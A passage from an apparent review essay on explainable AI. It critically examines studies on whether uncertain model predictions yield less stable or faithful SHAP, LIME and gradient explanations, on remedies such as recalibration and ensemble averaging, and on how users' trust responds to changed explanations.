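The broadest test comes from Mikriukov and colleagues. They used four public datasets: Wine Quality (good wines against poor ones), Dry Bean (seven varieties), Rice (two varieties) and Ecoli (eight locations of a protein in a cell). On each they trained five kinds of model, and they measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the predicted probability across an ensemble:

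| Model | Source of the uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|
| Random forest | Its own 100 decision trees |
| Logistic regression | 20 versions trained on resampled data |
| Neural network | 50 passes with dropout left on |
| LightGBM and CatBoost, which add trees one after another | A separate random forest |

They explained the predictions with SHAP and LIME, and also used Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of it for models with gradients. Then they disturbed the inputs by adding noise, deleting values or swapping values between cases. For the neural network, they also used adversarial attacks, which look for the small change that disrupts a prediction most.

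Each disturbance came in several strengths. At each strength, they separately averaged the epistemic uncertainty and Kendall's tau between a case's original chart and its disturbed one, over up to 100 test cases. They then correlated the two averages across strengths. The correlation was usually below −0.6, their threshold for a strong link. It was stronger for SHAP than for LIME, and weaker for swapped values and for Ecoli, which had only 51 test cases.

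This result is weak evidence about individual predictions. Adding noise to Ana's data makes her look less like the applicants the bank has seen, so the model becomes less certain. The noise also moves her data further from its original values, so her chart changes. Both would happen even if, among ordinary applicants, uncertainty did not predict whose chart would change easily. The strongest noise had a standard deviation twice that of the feature. Noise that large makes the input describe a different applicant, so a good explanation should change.

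The correlations also use very few points, with seven strengths for ordinary disturbances and three or four for the attacks. With three points and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so it passes the −0.6 threshold only at −1. A random ordering gives −1 one time in six.

The image test has the same problem. Mikriukov and colleagues trained a network to tell healthy tomato leaves from two diseases, added noise to 100 test images at seven levels, including zero, and compared the noisy explanations with the clean ones. The correlation between average uncertainty and average similarity was −1.0 for both gradient methods, but this only means that every increase in noise raised average uncertainty and lowered average similarity. They also show a few images with the most certain and most uncertain predictions. At the highest noise level, similarity stayed above 0.47 for the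 most certain predictions and was about 0.3 for the most uncertain ones. That is closer to the right comparison, but they picked these images as illustrations.

### Comparing cases at the same noise level

A better test is to add the same amounts of noise to every case and see whether explanations change more for the uncertain ones. Mikriukov and colleagues did this on the Wine, Bean and Rice datasets, using random forests and SHAP. They measured uncertainty on the clean inputs, split the test cases into three equal groups (low, medium and high uncertainty), and drew 50 cases from each. They then added noise of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 standard deviations to each case, with ten random draws at each level.

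On all three datasets and at all three noise levels, rankings were most stable in the low-uncertainty group, slightly less stable in the medium group, and far less stable in the high group. Every group got the same amount of noise, and SHAP's exact version for trees adds no sampling noise, so the differences must come from the shape of the model around each case. This is the best evidence in the paper that uncertain predictions get less stable explanations.

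It is less clear that the uncertainty is epistemic. Suppose 70 of the 100 trees give an applicant a default probability of 1 and the other 30 give a probability of 0. The variance across trees is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, whether the trees differ because the bank has seen few similar applicants or because some similar applicants default and others repay. When every tree's probability is close to 0 or 1, the variance mostly measures how close the forest's average is to 50%. These trees could grow to a depth of 15, so many of them may have given probabilities that extreme. In that case, the grouped result would still hold for uncertainty in general, but it might be weak evidence about the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

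The test also leaves the model alone, so it doesn't cover stability under retraining, which the first link in the proposed chain is about.

### What a system gains by deferring uncertain cases

If uncertainty predicts instability, a system could withhold explanations when the model's uncertainty is too high. Mikriukov and colleagues tried this with 500 test cases from each of the three larger datasets. They added ten levels of noise to each case, up to 0.2 standard deviations, producing 5,000 noisy cases per dataset. They counted a noisy case's chart as stable if its Kendall's tau with the original case's chart was at least 0.7.

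When they deferred the more uncertain half, 73.5% of the remaining explanations were stable on Wine, 99.6% on Bean and 100% on Rice. To judge these numbers, one needs to know how many explanations were stable to begin with. The paper's precision (the stable share of what the system keeps) and recall (the share of all stable explanations that it keeps) imply the answer:

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{share kept}}{\text{recall}}, \qquad \text{for Wine } \frac{0.735 \times 0.5}{0.570} \approx 0.645$$

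The same arithmetic gives the stable share among the deferred cases.

| Share of explanations that were stable | Wine | Bean | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | about 65% | 81% | 88% |
| More certain half (kept) | 73.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| More uncertain half (deferred) | 55% | 63% | 75% |
| Most uncertain tenth | 62% | 11% | 33% |

On Bean and Rice, the unstable explanations are mostly among the very uncertain cases. Deferring half the cases is therefore too much, because most of the withheld explanations would have been stable. On Bean, when the system defers 30% of cases, 98.9% of the remaining explanations are stable. It keeps 85% of all stable explanations, compared with 61% when it defers half.

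On Wine, by contrast, explanations for the most uncertain tenth of cases were almost as stable as those for the whole dataset, so a warning on those cases would have been nearly useless. High certainty was more informative, since 93% of explanations were stable in the most certain tenth. Mikriukov and colleagues point out that uncertainty can sort cases only if it varies between them. For the random forests, the standard deviation of uncertainty was 0.5 times its mean on Wine, compared with about 1.5 times on Bean and Rice. The researchers suspect that subjective quality ratings keep the uncertainty of every wine above some minimum.

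Some of the gain may again come from the noise. This experiment measured uncertainty on the noisy inputs and pooled all ten noise levels, so deferring uncertain cases could also have removed the noisiest ones.

The gains were smaller with LIME and a neural network, and on one dataset stability fell. Deferring half the cases raised average stability from 0.635 to 0.692 on Bean and from 0.751 to 0.811 on Rice. On Wine, it fell from 0.747 with no deferral to 0.725 at 50% and 0.722 at 70%. The drop is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and Mikriukov and colleagues describe stability there as nearly constant. But it fell at every step, so uncertainty was no help in identifying the unstable LIME charts on this dataset.

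Deferral saves computation. LIME needed 5,000 model evaluations for each explanation and the uncertainty estimate needed 50, so explaining half the cases took about 51% as many evaluations as explaining all of them. On Wine, though, deferring cases at random would have saved as much computation.

### Are uncertain explanations also less faithful?

Mikriukov and colleagues argue that explanations of uncertain predictions are less faithful as well as less stable. To test this, they took the features that SHAP ranked highest for a case, replaced up to five of them with their medians from the training data, and measured how much the prediction changed. If those features mattered to the prediction, replacing them should change it a lot. The prediction changed much more for low-uncertainty cases than for high-uncertainty or random ones.

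This may partly reflect how the shift was measured. Mikriukov and colleagues used the squared change in log-odds, a sensible choice because probabilities barely move near 0% and 100%. But confident predictions have large log-odds, so removing a feature tends to change them more. Suppose a model's log-odds are the sum of three feature scores, a median applicant scores zero on each, and SHAP recovers the scores exactly. One applicant has scores of 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5, for log-odds of 4.0 and a 98% risk. Another has a tenth of each, for log-odds of 0.4 and a 60% risk. Removing the top feature changes the first applicant's log-odds by 2.5 and the second's by 0.25. The squared change is 100 times larger for the first applicant, though both explanations are perfectly faithful.

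A fairer test would compare, within each case, the effect of removing SHAP's top features with the effect of removing other features chosen at random. If the ratio between the two effects were the same in both groups, the explanations would be about equally good at identifying the features that matter.

A second experiment is less exposed to this problem because it uses shares. Mikriukov and colleagues added columns of pure noise to each dataset, retrained the models and measured how much of the total SHAP score went to the real features. That share was smaller for high-uncertainty cases than for low-uncertainty ones, with more of the score going to the noise columns. This is a reason to distrust the charts of uncertain cases as guides to the world. The charts may still be faithful to the model, because a model trained on noise columns may really use them.

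In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) simulated an electric steel furnace, so they knew exactly how strongly each input affected the carbon in the steel. As they added noise to the training data, the models got worse and the gradient-based explanations moved away from the true effects. SHAP and LIME scored poorly even without noise, though Kantz and colleagues note that their scoring favours methods that measure slopes. These results concern the quality of the whole model, so they don't show whether a user, such as a bank, could spot individual bad explanations.

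### Explanations of ambiguous cases

Zhu and colleagues tested aleatoric uncertainty, which is high when similar cases have different outcomes. On ten small public datasets, they correlated it with the ratio $L$, the largest change in SHAP scores relative to a small change in the input. They averaged the rank correlations over 100 runs.

With the entropy-based estimate, the correlation was positive on all ten datasets. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 and averaged 0.32, so scores tended to be somewhat less robust for more ambiguous cases. With an estimate based on a case's nearest neighbours, the correlation was negative on three of the ten datasets.

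Zhu and colleagues suggest that cases with high epistemic uncertainty obscure the correlation, because nobody can tell how ambiguous a case is if the model has seen few like it. They therefore removed the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty and recalculated the correlations. Whether this helped depended on how they estimated uncertainty. With the nearest-neighbour estimate, the average correlation roughly doubled, from about 0.2 to 0.43, and on one dataset it rose from −0.31 to 0.52. With the entropy estimate, the average fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.27, and on the breast cancer data it dropped from 0.36 to 0.07.

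Some of the link could come from the shape of the probability curve. In a logistic model, a small change in the log-odds moves a probability of 50% about five times as far as one of 95%. Aleatoric uncertainty is also highest at 50%. If SHAP explains the probability, its scores will move more there, and this will register in $L$ as a loss of robustness even when the ranking of the scores stays the same. Kendall's tau, which Mikriukov and colleagues use, avoids this problem because it compares only the rankings.

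### Instability among models that agree

Models can agree on a prediction and still explain it differently, so their agreement doesn't show that an explanation is reliable. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* reports 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models that put a case in the same class. In 35.4% of them, the two SHAP rankings had a rank correlation below 0.5.

The disagreement was mostly between different types of model. A linear model gives each feature a fixed weight, so it can't represent, for example, a benefit from education that depends on experience, whereas a tree-based model can. The two may classify everyone the same way but still assign different importance to the features, and the paper proves that under its assumptions more data will not remove this difference. An ensemble made of one type of model would miss this disagreement. One weakness of the 35.4%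 figure is that it counts models as agreeing whenever they choose the same class, even if one puts Ana's risk at 51% and the other at 99%.

Correlated features can also make explanations unstable within one type of model. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and trained 20 tree-based models on each with different seeds. On 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features swapped order in more than 10% of comparisons. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 to 99. This rise is partly due to the criterion, because one unstable pair is enough to count and datasets with more features have many more pairs. Unstable rankings are still common, but the cause here is a property of the whole dataset, so it can't help the bank tell whether Ana's chart is less stable than anyone else's.

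### Plausible explanations of text

The main counter-evidence comes from text classification. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) trained five small language models on three datasets in which people had marked the words that justified the label. They measured plausibility, meaning how well the words an explanation ranks highest match the words people marked. They also added noise to the text, including misspellings, synonyms and blanked-out words, and measured epistemic uncertainty with dropout.

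If uncertainty made explanations worse, its correlation with plausibility should be negative. With the noisy texts included, the sign depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | Texts with human markings | Correlation of epistemic uncertainty with plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 62 | −0.38 to −0.07 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 1,659 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 1,142 | 0.10 to 0.45 |

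The ranges cover the five models and four gradient-based explanation methods. The only dataset with the expected sign is also by far the smallest.

Marjanović and colleagues propose that models trained on messy social-media text learn to find the important words even when they are unsure. That is possible, but they did not vary the amount of noise in training, and their three datasets could differ in many other ways. Their plausibility score also tends to be higher when people have marked a larger share of a text's words. If ambiguous tweets are short and have most of their words marked, the correlation between uncertainty and plausibility could be positive whatever the model does. On the unaltered SemEval texts, this correlation was between 0.18 and 0.25 for every model and method. Because the values are so similar, a property of the texts seems to me a more likely cause than a skill of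 the models.

This does not contradict the stability results, because plausibility is a different property. In one of the film reviews, "an artful intelligent film", a person would mark "artful" and "intelligent". An explanation that switches between those two words whenever someone adds a typo is unstable but always plausible, while one that always highlights "film" is stable but implausible.

Marjanović and colleagues' stability results tend to support the expected link. They compared each explanation with the one for the same text after altering 5% of its words. Explanations changed least when words were replaced with synonyms, which also reduced accuracy little, and changed more under types of noise that reduced accuracy more. Explanations were also less stable on HateXplain, where the models performed worst. These results compare whole conditions, so they have the same weakness as Mikriukov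 and colleagues' headline correlation.

### Do more complex models give less stable explanations?

Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, found that LIME's charts varied more from run to run when the model was more complex. They measured complexity using the decision boundary, where a model's classification flips. For each case, they looked for the nearest point on the boundary and counted how many other boundary points were at most 5% farther away. On a diabetes dataset, the average count was 3.7 for logistic regression, 21.6 for a neural network with three hidden layers, and 29.8 for a support vector machine with a curved boundary.

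Across five models, complexity and explanation uncertainty had a correlation of 0.836. With only five points, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 8% of the time. Still, the mechanism is plausible. If several stretches of border lie equally close to a case and slope in different directions, each run of LIME samples a different mix of them and fits a different line. Madaan and colleagues used this to predict that a case would have a stable chart if its second-nearest border point was at least 5% further away than the nearest. They were right about 89% of the cases they predicted to be stable, and they identified 95% of all stable cases.

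The experiment measures only the noise from rerunning the explanation method. A complex model could predict a case with very high confidence and still have a complicated decision boundary nearby.

Larger models are not necessarily more complex in this sense either. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that explanations were more stable for larger language models. They scored each word by how much the model's confidence dropped when they removed it, then checked whether the top-scoring word changed after typos, deletions, reordering or paraphrase. It changed in 47% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, two older models with a little over 100 million parameters, compared with 15% for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 8% for one with 70 billion.

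The average combines very different results for different kinds of change. Deleting words changed the top word 83% of the time in the small models, but synonyms and paraphrases changed it only about 3% of the time. The small and large models also differ in design, so size may not be the cause, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

The small models almost never changed their classification. RoBERTa's consistency rounded to 100% across 10,800 altered texts, some of which had lost a fifth of their words. Zhang and colleagues call this a paradox because the label is robust even though the reason for it isn't. But consistency would also be perfect if a model gave nearly the same answer to every text, in which case its top word would come from a set of tiny, almost equal scores.

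### Written explanations from language models

Language models can also write explanations in prose. *Are AI Explanations Dependable?*, an article by the business-software company Workday, reports that these explanations scored only 0.51 out of 1 for consistency, even when the change to the underlying data was trivial. The article is based on *RobustExplain* (2026), a study by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Workday.

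Researchers gave four language models a shopper's history from an invented online shop and a recommended item, and asked them to explain the recommendation. Then they altered the history and asked again. The alterations were stray clicks, shuffled dates, purchases that might belong to someone else, a shift in interests, and missing details, each at five levels of severity. With 20 shoppers, this gave 500 pairs of explanations per model. The consistency score combined overlap in words, keywords and phrases with similarity in length.

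The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.53, and the two smallest scored 0.49. Severity made almost no difference, with an average of 0.533 for the mildest changes and 0.524 for the most severe. The kind of change didn't matter much either. A shift in interests, which replaced up to half of the history and ought to change the explanation, scored 0.512, while stray clicks scored 0.509.

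Workday concludes that the models reacted to the mere presence of a change, but the experiment lacks the necessary control of explaining the same unaltered history twice. Language models often choose their words partly at random, and two paraphrases of one reason share only some of their words. If an unaltered history also scored about 0.5, the models would not have been reacting to the changes at all, and one would expect a flat line across severities. In one published example, about a smartphone, the two explanations are worded quite differently but give mostly the same reason. The first cites a consistent interest in mobile devices, and the second, after some stray clicks, cites browsing across electronics and other categories.

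The prompt also told the models which item to justify, so they were not explaining their own decisions. *RobustExplain* did not measure how certain the models were, so it can't show whether uncertainty makes written explanations less stable. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) avoids the problem of wording by looking at the model's answer. It grades the strength of each alteration, then checks whether the model changes its answer after strong alterations and keeps it after weak ones. When the input was altered, models often changed their answers after weak alterations as well as strong ones. Alterations to their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, had less effect. A weak alteration to the input can therefore change the answer,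 in which case a new explanation may accurately describe a new decision.

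## Can explanations be made steadier, or their uncertainty be reported?

Most of the evidence that uncertainty makes explanations unstable is correlational. Remedies can provide a better test, because if correcting a model's uncertainty also improves its explanations, the link is causal. Deferring uncertain cases can't test this, since it changes neither the model nor the explanation. Recalibrating the model's confidence comes closest to such a test. Most other remedies average explanations over many models or report how much the explanations vary.

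### Why some methods query the model on unusual inputs

KernelSHAP, LIME and occlusion all score features by running the model on altered inputs. To score Ana's debt, the bank might set her other three features to their averages, then compare the model's predictions for her actual debt and for average debt. Some of these inputs describe people unlike any in the bank's records, such as someone with very high debt and an average credit score. With photographs, these methods may black out half the pixels. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary inputs can still be badly miscalibrated on inputs like these.

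Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured calibration error in neural networks for tabular data and images as they replaced more of the input. The error usually grew, but for one image classifier, ResNet50, it was highest when they replaced only a little.

The standard way to correct confidence is temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits by a constant $T$. For example, log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 88%, and dividing them by $T = 2$ gives 73%. Analysts normally choose $T$ using intact inputs, which can make confidence less well calibrated on altered inputs. For a vision transformer, another image classifier, the largest calibration error rose from 0.26 to 0.31.

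### How calibration error distorts importance

Decker and colleagues define the predictive power of a set of features $S$ as the amount by which knowing those features reduces the model's average loss. The loss on one case is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. Averaged over many cases, it has three parts: the uncertainty about the outcome $Y$, minus the information that the model's outputs carry about $Y$, plus the calibration error. If every feature is replaced by a fixed value, the output is the same for everyone and carries no information. Subtracting the loss with $S$ known from the loss with everything replaced gives

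$$v(S) = \underbrace{D(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset)}_{\text{baseline bias}} + \underbrace{I(f_S; Y)}_{\text{information}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(f_S)}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

Here $f_S$ is the model's output when it receives only the features in $S$. The baseline bias measures how far $f_\emptyset$, the output with every feature replaced, is from the true overall rates $P_Y$.

Suppose the bank's overall default rate is 12%, and the model predicts 12% when all features are replaced, so the baseline bias is zero. Half the applicants have low debt and default 2% of the time; the other half have high debt and default 22% of the time. Knowing an applicant's group provides 0.079 bits of information. If the model, given debt alone, predicts 2% and 50%, its calibration error is 0.120 bits. The predictive power of debt is then 0.079 − 0.120 = −0.041, so debt appears to make the predictions worse,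 even though the model uses it to tell the two groups apart.

This result concerns importance across all applicants. For a single chart, Decker and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared difference between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated model:

$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert \phi - \phi^* \rVert^2 \le 2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. At 95% probability, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley scores for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared difference cannot exceed 4. The bound therefore excludes no possible difference, and the case for an effect on individual charts depends on the experiments.

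### Recalibrating for each level of replacement

Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, uses a different temperature depending on how much of the input the explanation method has replaced:

1. Divide the possible shares of replaced features into ten equal ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%.
2. For each range, take 200 labelled cases and make ten altered copies of each, with a random choice of features replaced.
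3. Find the temperature that minimises the loss on those 2,000 copies.
4. When explaining a prediction, check how many features each query replaces, and divide the logits by the temperature for that range before computing SHAP or LIME as usual.

Temperature scaling doesn't change which class the model ranks first. Using a single temperature also preserves the ranking of SHAP scores for the log-odds, but ReCalX can change that ranking because its temperature varies between queries.

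The method reduced the largest calibration error by 80% to 97% for the image classifiers, and by 7% to 92% for the tabular networks. Decker and colleagues then altered 200 images very slightly and measured how much the explanations changed. The average change in the explanations fell by 3% to 23% across all 24 combinations of four classifiers, three explanation methods and two ways of replacing pixels. For feature ablation, which involves no random sampling, the reduction was 8% to 19%.

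This is evidence that wrong confidence on altered inputs causes some of the instability. But the instability fell much less than the calibration error, so most of it probably has other causes. Unless the measure adjusts for the size of the scores, part of the reduction could come from smaller scores, since less confident outputs tend to vary less. ReCalX corrects calibration, which is different from reducing epistemic uncertainty, and the experiments don't show whether the most uncertain predictions benefited most.

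The explanations also identified informative features better. On a dataset of electricity prices, retraining the network without the three features ranked highest after recalibration raised its loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original top three. The same team's earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), compared SHAP scores with the parts of images that people consider important. The rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240 for one classifier and from 0.196 to 0.221 for another, but remained weak.

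Neither test shows that the charts became more faithful to the original model. Retraining shows which features are useful to a new model, and people's markings measure how plausible the charts look to them. ReCalX also changes the function it explains. If it turned Ana's 30% into 25%, her bars would add up to 25% and wouldn't match a screen that still showed 30%. If the bank's model is overconfident about people with heavy debt, a chart that corrects for this could hide a fault the bank needs to know about.

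### Training the model many times

Another approach is to accept that explanations vary and measure the variation. *RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) begins with a leukaemia dataset of 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements. Three models trained on different splits of the data classified all their test patients correctly, but the three most important genes differed from model to model.

RoSHAP draws a random sample of the data with replacement, trains a model on it and computes SHAP scores for the cases left out. It then adds up the absolute scores for each feature. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of importance for every feature, which RoSHAP condenses into one number:

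$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

$P_0$ is the share of runs in which the feature scores zero, $m$ is the median of its non-zero totals and $s$ is the standard deviation of its totals. A feature that never scores zero, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, gets 50. A feature that scores zero in a tenth of runs, with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 6, gets only 21.6. The same runs can also show how much each of Ana's bars varies.

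Xiang and colleagues tested the score on simulated data with 1,000 features, only ten of which carried any signal. The score ranked eight of the ten in the top 12 with either 1,000 runs or ten, but the lowest of them ranked 85th with 1,000 runs and 317th with ten. A single SHAP run ranked only four or five in the top 12 (the paper's text and table disagree) and placed the strongest signal 669th.

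That single run was probably unusual, because the strongest signal contributed in all 1,000 repeated runs. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the benefit. It also doesn't include a plain average of SHAP scores over the same runs, so it is unclear how much the formula adds beyond training more models. On another dataset, of molecules labelled as musks or non-musks, models that used RoSHAP's top features performed about as well as those that used features chosen by other methods. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to many features being similarly important.

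The formula can also undervalue features that substitute for each other. Suppose retraining shifts importance between debt and credit score, so that each has a median importance of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and their total is always 20. Each gets a RoSHAP score of 20. A less important feature with a median of 7 and a standard deviation of 1 gets 49 and ranks above both.

RoSHAP resamples the data, but Xiang and colleagues leave randomness in the model itself to future work. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), models that performed almost equally well but started from different random weights often had markedly different attributions. On the image datasets, requiring the models to perform closer to the best one barely changed how similar their attributions were, so keeping only the best models is unlikely to make explanations consistent.

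### Drawing explanations from a Bayesian network

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, instead of one fixed set. Each draw from the posterior is a complete network with its own prediction and attribution, so many draws give a distribution of attributions. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) introduced an early version of this approach, B-LRP, which shows a chosen percentile of the distribution. A low percentile gives a cautious explanation that keeps only the features that nearly all draws score highly.

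Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, generalise this to any attribution method and any way of sampling models. Their uncertainty-aware relevance attribution operator (UA-RAO) summarises the distribution by its mean, spread or percentiles, or by the set of features that exceed a threshold in a chosen share of draws. Exact posteriors are usually impractical to compute, so they tried three approximations:

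- Monte Carlo dropout, with 20 draws.
- The Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution around the trained weights, also with 20 draws.
- An ensemble of five networks trained from different seeds.

They prove that the resulting average can be wrong for two reasons: too few draws, or a poor approximation of the posterior. More draws reduce only the first error, which can be large. For a score between 0 and 1, their bound on it is 0.61 with five draws and 0.30 with 20, at 95% confidence.

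Chen and colleagues tested the operator on simulated voltage faults whose exact timing they knew. They used occlusion to find the part of the signal that mattered to the classifier, then measured how much that part overlapped with the fault, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of the 15 fault types fill nearly the whole signal, so almost any explanation scores about 0.997 on them. The table covers the other seven.

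| Source of the explanations | Overlap with the fault | Share of total score inside the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.257 | 0.173 |
| Average over five-network ensemble | 0.299 | 0.147 |
| Average over Laplace draws | 0.257 | 0.165 |
| Average over dropout draws | 0.252 | 0.184 |

Only the ensemble improved the overlap, but it also reduced the share of the score inside the fault. Its overlap was better for only five of the seven fault types. Laplace and dropout draws stay close to one trained network, which may be why averaging them changed little. The results suggest that averaging over different networks can cancel some errors, but they are weak evidence that accounting for model uncertainty improves explanations in general.

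The ensemble's average explanation was also unstable when the input changed. Adding noise with 1% of the signal's power reduced the correlation between the original and new average explanations to 0.11 for these seven fault types. Even noise with 0.1% of the signal's power reduced it to 0.29.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the reported ranges were the right width. A range built from four of the ensemble's networks contained the fifth network's score 60.1% of the time, almost exactly the expected 60%, so the range describes the ensemble's own variation well. But if all five networks gave the same wrong explanation, the range would be very narrow and still pass the test.

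### What averaging can hide

Suppose half the bank's models attribute Ana's 18 points above the baseline entirely to her debt, and the other half entirely to her credit score. The average chart gives nine points to each, which matches none of the models. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a less extreme version of this. They sampled many explanations of one picture of trousers from a network with dropout, and grouped them into seven clusters with visibly different patterns. They suggest showing the average of each cluster along with its size. In Ana's case, the clerk would then see that there are two competing explanations.

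Another option is to report only the feature rankings that the models share. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* describes a 2023 proposal for consensus partial orders, which can leave some features unranked relative to each other. Ana's chart would then put neither debt nor credit score first. The shared rankings depend on which models the bank includes.

An average explanation can still be faithful if the bank uses the average prediction. Bykov and colleagues prove that, for gradients and Integrated Gradients, averaging the explanations gives the same result as explaining the average prediction. If the bank uses only one of the models, the average explanation describes a different model from the one that assessed Ana. The bank could explain only that model, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes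 one arbitrary model among many equally good ones.

Agreement also doesn't mean that the models are right. Xiang and colleagues trained an image classifier 50 times and combined its explanations for a photograph of a car that it had mistaken for a bird. The combined map mostly highlighted the sky. The map may explain the mistake accurately and could help a developer find the cause, but its stability is no reason to believe the prediction.

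### Attributing the uncertainty to features

A system can also show which features make the model uncertain about Ana's risk. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (March 2026) compares ways of doing this on wine quality ratings and handwritten digits. All use the variance of each feature's score across runs with dropout or a similar method left on.

The study uses eight metrics. These are the wine results with Monte Carlo dropout, for three of the five attribution methods:

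| Metric | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity: how evenly the uncertainty is spread (lower is better) | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Repeatability of the scores' proportions (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Repeatability of the ranking (higher is better) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Feature flipping: remaining uncertainty after replacing top features (lower is better) | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
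| Relative change after a small change in the input (lower is better) | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Rise in a feature's rank after it gets an extreme value (higher is better) | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |
| Match with the first-order rule, by proportions (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Match with the first-order rule, by ranking (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

SHAP has the best result for stability under small input changes but almost the worst possible result for repeating its ranking. Its complexity score is 2.38, just below the 2.40 maximum for 11 features, which occurs when every feature gets an equal share. Its charts must therefore be nearly flat, which probably explains both results. Flat charts barely change when the input does, and their proportions look the same on every run, but tiny differences decide the ranking. The version of SHAP in this study relies on random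 sampling, so the charts may mostly show sampling noise, which Chau and colleagues found to be about equal across features.

The extreme-value metric is also easy to misread. With 11 features, one that rises from last to first place scores 0.91, while one that falls from first to last scores −10. Random rankings would average about −0.65, so SHAP's −0.50 is close to chance and doesn't show that extreme values make features look less uncertain.

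Feature flipping has the same problem that ReCalX is meant to correct. Replacing a feature can create an unusual input and add new uncertainty, so the test may penalise a correct attribution. On the digits, attribution methods hardly agreed on which cases scored well, with an average correlation of 0.04. The metrics based on extreme values and on the first-order rule are both meant to measure whether uncertainty reaches the right features, but they were almost uncorrelated. The study interprets them as complementary, though one of them may measure something else.

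Attributing uncertainty to features can show the bank what data to collect, though it doesn't make the original chart steadier. Bley and colleagues used such attributions to find features underrepresented in the training data, then reduced the uncertainty by retraining on a better dataset. Measuring explanation stability before and after such retraining would test the proposed link more directly than recalibration does.

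## Do inconsistent explanations lower trust and satisfaction?

Whether users mind unstable explanations matters because making explanations steadier takes extra computation, and averaging can hide real disagreement between models. Experiments suggest that a change in the explanation alone has little effect on trust or satisfaction. People react more to whether an explanation fits what they already believe and, with written explanations, to contradictions. None of these experiments varied how uncertain the model was, so they test only how users respond to explanations, not how uncertainty affects the explanations.

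### An update that changes only the reasons

*Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) is the closest match to retraining the bank's model. Its participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, they judged whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous, using five features such as gill spacing. For each mushroom, they guessed, saw a model's prediction and the two features that SHAP ranked as supporting it most, and then gave a final answer. They never learned whether they or the model had been right.

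After 15 mushrooms, Wang and Yin announced that the model was being updated. Everyone had seen the same model until then, but each participant now saw one of three retrained versions. To make the versions' explanations differ, they retrained the model on skewed samples. One sample consisted mostly of mushrooms with smooth caps, so the model could learn little from cap surface. They chose 15 mushrooms for which the old model and all three new ones made the same predictions. Top-2 feature agreement with the old model's explanations averaged 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 for the three versions. Because the predictions were identical, any difference between the groups should come from the explanations.

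Participants rated their trust and satisfaction on seven-point scales before and after the update. Wang and Yin measured reliance as the share of final answers that matched the model's prediction.

The analysis covers the 361 participants who passed the attention checks. Those whose explanations changed noticed the change only slightly. When asked whether the new model used very different features, the group with an agreement of 0.6 scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than the group whose explanations stayed the same (95% interval 0.02 to 0.46). The group with an agreement of 0.1 scored 0.20 higher (−0.03 to 0.43), so replacing both features was no more noticeable on average than replacing one. Trust, satisfaction and reliance did not reliably change in any group.

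Many participants may have missed the change because they had not learned how the old model behaved. Just before the update, Wang and Yin asked participants three questions about how the model would classify typical mushrooms, and only 98 (27%) answered all three correctly.

Wang and Yin ran a path analysis on data from these 98 people, fitting a regression for each step of a proposed causal chain. In this chain, less similar explanations make people perceive a larger change, which makes them think the new model is more accurate, which in turn raises trust, satisfaction and reliance. Every step was significant and positive. They suggest that people expect updates to improve a product and so treat a big change as a sign of a big improvement, in which case inconsistent explanations could increase trust.

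The chain implies that the changed explanations should have raised satisfaction, but they did not. Wang and Yin suspect that another effect worked in the opposite direction. The experiment also randomised only the first step in the chain. The link between perceived change and perceived accuracy is a correlation between two answers on the same questionnaire, which would also appear if some participants tended to agree with any statement.

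### The same test with loans

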